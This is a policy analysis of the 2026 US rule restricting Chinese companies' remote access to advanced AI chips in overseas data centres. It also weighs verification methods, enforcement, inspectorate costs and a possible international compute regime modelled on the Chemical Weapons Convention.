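*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts these rentals indirectly, by controlling the chips. Sellers need a licence to export or re-export covered AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company, directly or through an intermediary. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. BIS reviews applications case by case.

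In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A seller who never asks about a data centre's tenants is therefore taking a risk, and has a much weaker defence than one who asks, checks the answers and is still deceived by a convincing front company.

The duty continues after the first sale. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and two years later starts renting them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original export. The rule still covers the chips if they are put into a foreign-made server.

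Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which should worry a neocloud that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. The legal basis for regulating these existing services is weaker than for new sales. Stanciuc notes that BIS built its powers around the movement of goods, and no goods move when a running service continues. The House has passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, but the Senate has not. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

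Two gaps remain. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also notes that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Selling chips to an American site is not an export, so it does not trigger the rule.

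The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will also be applying a rule written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never before seen BIS apply a rule it did not write.

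### How much computing the limit allows

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, the speed score that BIS gives each chip. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

chips allowed = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

| Chip | TPP | Chips allowed | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | about 760 | 95 |
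| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 330 | 42 |

A GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, so Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would be at least eighteen times the limit.

The limit is currently strict for training. A run of 10^26 operations, which 16,000 H100s could finish in 90 days, would take 760 H100s more than five years. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, within two years 760 H100s could train an equally capable model in 90 days. BIS would then have to lower the limit or accept that it no longer prevents such training.

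BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting one cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer, however, could rent 750 H100s from each of 22 unconnected providers, or 16,500 in all, and each provider would see only one modest account. At $2 per chip-hour, 90 days would cost about $3.2 million per provider, which would not look suspicious for a start-up. American drug officials faced the same tactic when groups of people each bought a legal quantity of cold medicine for one producer.

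Splitting the work slows the training of a single large model, although better distributed training methods are reducing the slowdown. Other work, such as answering users' questions, producing training data or testing many small models, is easy to split.

Detecting a customer that splits its computing among several accounts requires someone to see all of them. Providers could report large customers and their ultimate parents to one office, which would add up each customer's use. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the licensing limit. The CWC requires a declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the quantity that triggers inspection. At the same ratio, a licensing limit of 12 million TPP would mean a reporting threshold of about 76 H100s, and a customer that wanted 16,000 without appearing in any report would need more than 200 accounts. If it opened them under several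 company names, the office would have to compare owners and payments to link them.

### What a plant shows and a server does not

The nearest chemical equivalent to checking how a customer uses chips is the part of a CWC inspection that compares a plant's equipment and output with its declared purpose. This works because secret production needs particular equipment, leaves residues that a laboratory may be able to identify, and takes time to set up and clean up.

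Operators can change what a data centre is used for just by running different software, and the chips' working memory keeps nothing once the job ends. A visitor with the right instruments could tell some kinds of work apart. Large training runs tend to draw power in a regular rhythm and produce heavy traffic between servers, whereas demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. But those signals do not show whether a model is learning to design medicines or cyberattacks.

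The recommender exemption depends on this kind of distinction. ByteDance runs one of the world's best-known recommender systems, so it has a genuine reason to rent chips for the exempt purpose. But it also develops advanced AI models, and if it used some of the chips for that, the company renting them out would probably see no difference. Iraq's pesticide company was convincing for a similar reason, but inspectors could at least compare its purchases with the needs of Iraqi farms.

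### Identity, bills and proof

Customer identification is the simplest check. A provider establishes who signed the contract, who owns the company and who pays, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales already requires this of buyers in China, along with "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia has also asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a share that has ranged from 30 to 49 per cent, according to Parekh. Partners must sort their customers by nationality to follow that request, so the task is feasible, but the ceiling also gives them a reason to classify doubtful customers as non-Chinese.

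Providers also record how many chips each customer used, and for how long, because they need this information for billing. These records do not show what the customer computed, but they are enough to apply a limit such as 12 million TPP if the provider is honest and has identified the customer correctly.

To check that, a verifier can repeat part of the work. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, which proposed the directory of chip owners, describes a method along these lines:

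1. During training, the chips regularly record a sealed fingerprint of the model's current state.
2. The customer keeps the full saved states and the training data.
3. A verifier later chooses a few intervals at random and repeats the training from one saved state to the next.
4. If the results agree with the fingerprints, the customer's account of those intervals is credible.

If 5 per cent of intervals were false, repeating 59 of them would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat might try to exploit.

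This method confirms that a declared job took place, but the customer may have run another job as well. The verifier therefore needs something like the material balance of a chemical plant:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours billed − chip-hours in verified jobs

If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, the bill covers 2.16 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 1.9 million of those, the other 260,000 are equivalent to about 120 chips running for the full 90 days. Failed runs and idle chips could explain much of that gap.

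Confidential computing is a more private alternative. This protected mode, available on Nvidia's chips since the H100, encrypts a customer's work and can help a server sign a report of the software it has loaded. But in October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to undermine such reports. The attack requires access to the server, so a remote customer would need help from the data centre to carry it out. The reports are therefore more useful against a dishonest customer than against a dishonest data centre operator or government.

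| Check | What it can establish | Maturity | What others learn about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who signs, owns and pays | In commercial use | Owners and finances |
| Usage records | How many chips, for how long | In commercial use, but kept separately by each provider | Size and timing of projects |
| Signed software reports | Which program a server loaded | On sale, with known physical attacks | A fingerprint of the program |
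| Repeating part of the work | Whether a declared job took place | Research | Parts of the model and its training data |

Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research institute RAND concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers, but that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attack. The two checks that are ready for use can support a rule about who rents chips and how many, but not yet a rule about what those chips may be used to compute.

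More detailed checks reveal more of the customer's private information. A verifier who repeats part of a training run needs some of the customer's most valuable secrets. One remedy is to run the check in a sealed facility that both sides have examined and that releases only a pass or fail result, but they would first have to agree on who builds the machines inside it.

### Objections from the providers

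Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' work, and many design their systems so that they can't. This is a good objection to content checks, but apart from the recommender exemption, the new rule depends on facts that a provider needs for its own accounts. BIS could ask tenants who claim the exemption for signed software reports, or it could abolish the exemption and license such uses individually.

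Providers may also not know who their real customers are, because some sell capacity to resellers. The rule covers indirect access, so a provider that ignores who its resellers sell to risks breaking it. A contract can require each reseller to identify its own large customers and let the provider cut off service if the reseller refuses. A determined reseller could still lie, but the provider would have evidence that it had asked.

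In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify all their foreign customers, and industry groups objected that the burden would drive business to foreign competitors. The November rule is less open to this criticism because it also applies to covered chips held by foreigners, and small customers fall below its limit. Nvidia makes a broader version of the argument. A representative told the *Wall Street Journal* that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide" (quoted in Parekh).

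There is already some evidence that customers will leave. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cites four people who say the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. Supporters of denial can argue that this is acceptable as long as the domestic chips are slower or in short supply. But the shift weakens assurance, because the work moves to data centres whose owners report nothing to outsiders.

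The sudden change has also been costly. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Those sales could supply the resale market that smugglers use. A provider can cut off a tenant who breaks the terms, but nobody can do this once the server has been smuggled into China. BIS could therefore license some existing rentals on condition that the provider reports usage every month, which would keep the chips where someone can count them.

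## Membership, enforcement and cost of an AI compute regime

A single government can set conditions on the chips its companies sell, but it needs other governments' agreement to inspect data centres abroad or add up a customer's usage across countries. Under the CWC, 193 governments have accepted comparable duties, and some of their reasons for joining would also apply to an agreement on chips.

### Why governments joined the CWC

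Most governments wanted the ban itself, because they had no chemical weapons and did not want to face any. The Chemical Weapons Convention also put the same duties on every member. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons, it required the United States and Russia to destroy theirs, so a small country that joined was not accepting a permanent disadvantage.

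Countries that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention lost almost all their trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with members. American chemical manufacturers supported ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing customers. This loss grew with each new member, since an outsider had fewer countries left to trade with.

Members also receive help. Article X provides for assistance to a member that faces a chemical attack, and Article XI promotes peaceful trade and the development of chemistry, according to NACWC. The OPCW ran 97 capacity-building activities for 2,765 experts in 2024, about 14 people per member. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing benefits in the same way. But training on this scale was probably a minor reason to join compared with the ban and the trade rules.

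### What a chip regime could offer

Trade restrictions would give countries a stronger incentive to join a chip regime than a chemical one, because so few countries control the chip supply. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands sold AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines only to members, an outsider would have few alternatives. The CWC, by contrast, needed 65 ratifications just to take effect. However, Taiwan probably could not sign a treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it would have to apply the rules through its own law.

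Importing countries would gain most from easier access. Malaysia or Brazil might accept a registry and inspections in return for release from the American licence requirement of November 2026. Countries with few data centres have less to declare and less to gain from faster licences, so they might prefer an offer of computing time. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that governments could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They are more cautious about transferring chips or knowledge, because the sender must accept the risk of misuse.

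Supplier countries have less reason to join, since they can already refuse sales. If they joined, they would get better information about where chips go after the first sale, and other governments would have to investigate missing chips. In return, American companies would have to open their own data centres to inspection, which present export rules do not require.

Without agreement on which AI models to forbid, a chip regime could not match the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, and it would be hard to give members equal duties. A limit on each country's computing power would preserve existing gaps between countries, even if the same rule applied to all. A duty to declare large training runs in advance would be easier to present as equal, because countries that are behind could still catch up.

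### How many chips China makes

China is the hardest country to persuade to join the regime with an offer of chips, because it makes its own. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, about 13 per cent of the global market. That is a 136 per cent increase, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts Chinese deliveries for 2025 much higher, at 1.65 million AI chips. The two counts probably differ mainly because they include different chips, a problem that a common control list would solve.

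China's share of computing power is much smaller than its share of chips, because its chips are slower. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches about the same figure by assuming that Huawei makes two million chips, a number it describes as very optimistic.

High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on Huawei's AI chip output. Huawei has stretched its supply with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with slower substitutes. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturing is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei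 processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar technology. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

China can also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about an eighth of the world's supply.

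China is also moving to control AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. Beijing has therefore accepted that a government may license AI exports, and its commerce ministry will gain experience in tracking them. But like other export controls, the draft restricts what foreigners can obtain, and it does not oblige China to disclose how many chips it has at home.

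### A regime without China

A regime that left China out could still cover about seven-eighths of the world's AI computing power. It could also reach some of the remaining eighth, because Chinese companies rent part of it in other countries. Members could trace smuggled chips, identify large customers and assure one another about their own training runs. They could also test registries and inspections before having to rely on them against a rival.

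The counterargument is that the missing eighth matters most. China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 175 times the capacity needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. The United States would be unlikely to limit its own developers under an agreement that provided no information about China. Between the two largest AI powers, the regime would therefore amount to a policy of denying chips to China, with better records. Members could assure one another of their compliance, but few of them worry about secret training runs in member countries such as the Netherlands or Japan.

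Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might not need an international agreement in the short term if strong export controls and security preserved its lead, because it could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law. This depends on the lead lasting and on American developers preventing the theft of their trained models.

China would need a reason to give up secrecy. Advance warning of American training runs could be one if, as in Daley's example, neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. The country that is ahead would gain less from such warning, so the United States, although it has proposed more of the controls, may be harder to persuade than China.

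Easier access to American chips would be a limited incentive for China to join, since Beijing has already held back H200s that Washington approved. Access to foreign memory would be more valuable because it would relieve the main constraint on Huawei. But China could use that memory to make more chips, so the United States would first want the registry to cover them. China would probably also demand an amnesty for smuggled chips, inspections in America on the same terms as those in China, and a registry that no American agency controls.

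The number of inspections would be a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from technical measurements. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. China and the United States might similarly begin with large declared data centres and leave military sites for later. This would make agreement easier but give each side an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

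### From clarification to the Security Council

Under the CWC, a government that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the Executive Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the government can request a special session of all members, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Article XII provides for sanctions, and the site reproduces it under the title *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes who decides at each stage.

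| Step | Who decides | How it was used on Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and clarification | Any member can ask; OPCW staff also raise problems | Questions about its declaration from 2014 |
| Request to correct a violation by a deadline | Executive Council, by two-thirds of all its members | 90-day deadline set in July 2020 |
| Suspension of rights | Conference of all members, by two-thirds of those voting if consensus fails | April 2021 |
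| Recommended collective measures, such as trade limits | Conference | November 2023 |
| Referral to the UN General Assembly and Security Council | Conference, or the Executive Council in grave and urgent cases | Both received the OPCW's decisions; Russia blocked stronger action |

Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country or authorise force.

Trapp, who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, thinks its compliance procedures worked well until chemical attacks in Syria divided the members. Before that, the OPCW had mostly dealt with governments that were late or lacked suitable laws, and it could offer them technical help or a timetable. Private discussion suits such cases, and Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) warns that formal requests for clarification give governments a public platform they can misuse.

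### Syria's suspension

Russia protected Syria in the Security Council by vetoing, in 2017, the renewal of the mandate for a joint OPCW-UN investigation that had found Syrian forces responsible for several chemical attacks. OPCW members responded in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In April 2020 its new investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

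That July, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of the three, according to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). The Conference then took away Syria's right to vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. No member had ever lost its rights before (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

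Oman Observer reports that 87 countries voted for the suspension, 15 voted against, including Russia and China, and 34 abstained. Abstentions do not count under the treaty, so the motion passed with 85 per cent. Under a slightly different rule, requiring two-thirds of all countries present, the 87 votes would have fallen short at 64 per cent, and Syria could have avoided even this limited penalty.

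In November 2023 the Conference recommended collective measures for the first time, asking members to prevent transfers of certain precursors, equipment and related technology to Syria (OPCW 2023). Many Western governments already had such controls, and the recommendation could not bind Russia. Despite these steps, the Assad government fell without completing its declaration.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once it had completed every required measure. Members later relaxed this condition through the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the Executive Council to consider "any progress made" but stated that the decision set no precedent. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). This was a sensible use of a weak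 sanction because it rewarded a new government for cooperating, without waiting for inspectors to finish their inventory.

Enforcement is harder still when the suspect is a major power. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the finding led to American sanctions but no official OPCW investigation. The OPCW did send a technical team at Ukraine's request that year, after an incident in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Two laboratories found the riot control agent CS in samples Ukraine had collected, but this does not by itself identify who used it.

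An AI agreement would face this problem from the start, because the United States and China both have vetoes. It should specify the consequences of a violation in advance and choose ones that members can impose themselves. Daley suggests enhanced inspections or a suspension of reciprocal market access. Members could also agree that chip deliveries to a country stop automatically when it refuses an inspection, and resume only if a large majority votes for that. A violator's ally would then have to win a vote instead of blocking one. Stopping deliveries would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on one that makes its own.

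Speed of enforcement matters more for AI than for chemical weapons, because a penalty cannot reverse the violation once a government has trained and copied a model. The OPCW suspended Syria 286 days after its Executive Council set the country a deadline, which is enough time for three 90-day training runs in succession. Inspectors would need authority to request access during a suspicious run, and members would have to decide within days.

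### Prosecutions, fines and informants

American chip controls carry stronger penalties than the CWC, but those penalties apply to people and companies rather than governments. A wilful export violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. The United States has charged seventeen people in its recent chip-smuggling investigations. The OPCW cannot bring charges itself and relies on its members' courts.

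These penalties reach only people whom the United States can arrest and companies that want to keep doing business with it. The amounts also look small compared with the smuggling trade. The Commerce Department's penalties for 2025 totalled $324 million across all kinds of export violations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia alone. The figures cover different offences and possibly different periods, but they suggest that the typical smuggler has little to fear from fines.

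BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025 for all its work, from writing rules to checking machine tools. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved thirteen times that amount. A larger budget would pay for more investigators, but officials would still have to decide which of thousands of sales to investigate.

Informants could help with enforcement. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. On a $50 million fine, the reward would be $5 million to $15 million, probably far more than a warehouse manager could earn by staying quiet. Rewards would also attract false claims from rivals and dismissed employees, so investigators would need to check tips against serial numbers, leases or payments. Rewards would be of little use inside China, where an informant would risk prison.

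### What an inspectorate would cost

The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days for its 200 industry visits in 2024, or about 11 per visit. At that rate, 500 data-centre visits a year would take about 5,600 inspector-days. The table also shows a shorter visit of six inspector-days (three inspectors working two days each) and a longer one of 21 inspector-days, as for a Schedule 1 chemical site.

| | Short visits | OPCW average | Long visits |
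|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days per visit | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Inspector-days per year | 3,000 | 5,600 | 10,500 |
| Inspectors | 30 | 56 | 105 |
| All staff | 90 | 168 | 315 |
| Staff cost | $22.5 million | $42 million | $79 million |
| Travel and test equipment | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Registry and remote checks | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total per year | about $63 million | about $82 million | about $119 million |

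Apart from the OPCW's inspector-days, these inputs are assumptions. Each inspector spends 100 days a year on site and needs two colleagues for analysis, computing, law and administration. Each employee costs $250,000 a year, including office space and benefits. Travel and equipment cost $40,000 per visit. The registry figure is a rough allowance.

The inspectorate would also need staff for emergencies. In 2024 the OPCW spent another 820 inspector-days on non-routine missions, more than a third of the time it spent on all its industry visits. The same proportion would add about 2,050 inspector-days to the middle estimate and raise its cost to roughly $97 million.

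Even at the highest estimate, the regime would cost little compared with the value of the trade it monitors. If manufacturers sold 10 million AI chips a year at $40,000 each, a levy of $10 per chip would raise $100 million and add 0.025 per cent to the price. Members could instead pay according to the number of chips they host. Either method would work better than equal contributions, which would make countries without large data centres pay for inspections in countries that have them.

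The table leaves out the costs of developing new verification hardware, securing military sites and interrupting customers' work, which could exceed the inspectorate's budget. The table is also based on the assumption that 500 visits a year are enough. With 5,000 sites, inspectors would reach a tenth of them each year, a higher rate than the OPCW's 4 per cent, but 500 visits would give much less assurance if cheaters could spread training across tens of thousands of small sites.

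### Published designs compared

Researchers have proposed regimes that differ mainly in how much they try to verify. Wasil and colleagues offer lessons from earlier agreements instead of a detailed plan. They suggest that an AI body will have to represent both leading AI powers and other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does the equivalent for nuclear technology by filling 13 of the 35 seats on its board according to nuclear capability and the rest by election.

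Harack and colleagues start from pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One version of their scheme needs special verification hardware in data centres and a separate, jointly verified data centre that can check sensitive work without revealing it. They think compliance with detailed rules on AI weapons would be much harder to verify, because the weapons are mobile and secret.

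Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that a government has submitted the right model for testing. One of their more practical ideas is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, for example 128. The group could still run models that answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join a larger training run, which requires exchanging much more data, and often. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code.

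They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, record its activity and control which other chips it could work with. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw most of their mechanisms from this work but use them to prevent forbidden training, not just detect it.

| Design | What it would verify | Who would run it | What must come first |
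|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Limits on AI development, in general terms | An international institution | Agreement on verification methods and powers |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computation in data centres | Left open; they discuss whether an international body is desirable | Verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations, absence of large runs, authentic model tests | Governments and international inspectors; enforcement is outside their scope | Secure supply chain, trusted computing sites, tamper-resistant processors |
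| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training below a set amount of computation | Regulators under a global agreement | Limits built into chips, a registry and production controls |
| Daley | Advance declaration of large runs | A jointly governed technical secretariat | Tests of what monitoring detects and reveals |

Inspectors should locate chips first, because they could do so with existing tools and every later check depends on knowing where the chips are. The other goals need equipment that both sides trust, and building that trust takes time. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. American and Chinese engineers could start similar tests before their governments agreed on a treaty, though two decades would be far too long for AI.

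### The case against a regime

Daley takes monitoring seriously but gives one of the best reasons to be wary of it, which is that even narrow reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. This is especially true when a rival combines the reports with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use. Better AI makes these inferences easier and may extract more from stored data years later. Governments will respond by providing less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Deleting old records and limiting each report to a yes or no answer would slow this cycle but not end it.

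A regime could also concentrate power. A body that can approve training runs or shut down hardware decides who may compete, while one that only counts chips has little control over their owners. Existing AI companies could use strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, and supplier countries could withhold chips for reasons unrelated to safety. Keeping the registry separate from licensing decisions and giving owners a right of appeal would reduce these risks. The risks are also a reason to postpone any remote shutdown power until a narrower system has worked for several years.

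Chipmakers fear losing sales to countries outside the regime. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said its market share in China has "dropped to zero", while Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. American controls are only part of the cause. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also points to Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which would probably continue if the controls ended.

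Restrictions may also make China develop substitutes faster. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links American export controls to quicker Chinese chip production, and suggests that scarcity encouraged Chinese developers to work more efficiently. This is a correlation, and Beijing was supporting its chip industry long before the 2022 controls. So far, Huawei has replaced Nvidia in the Chinese market much faster than it has matched Nvidia's total output. But Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease as domestic production grows through 2030. An offer of foreign memory in return for inspections would therefore be worth more to China now than at the end of the decade.
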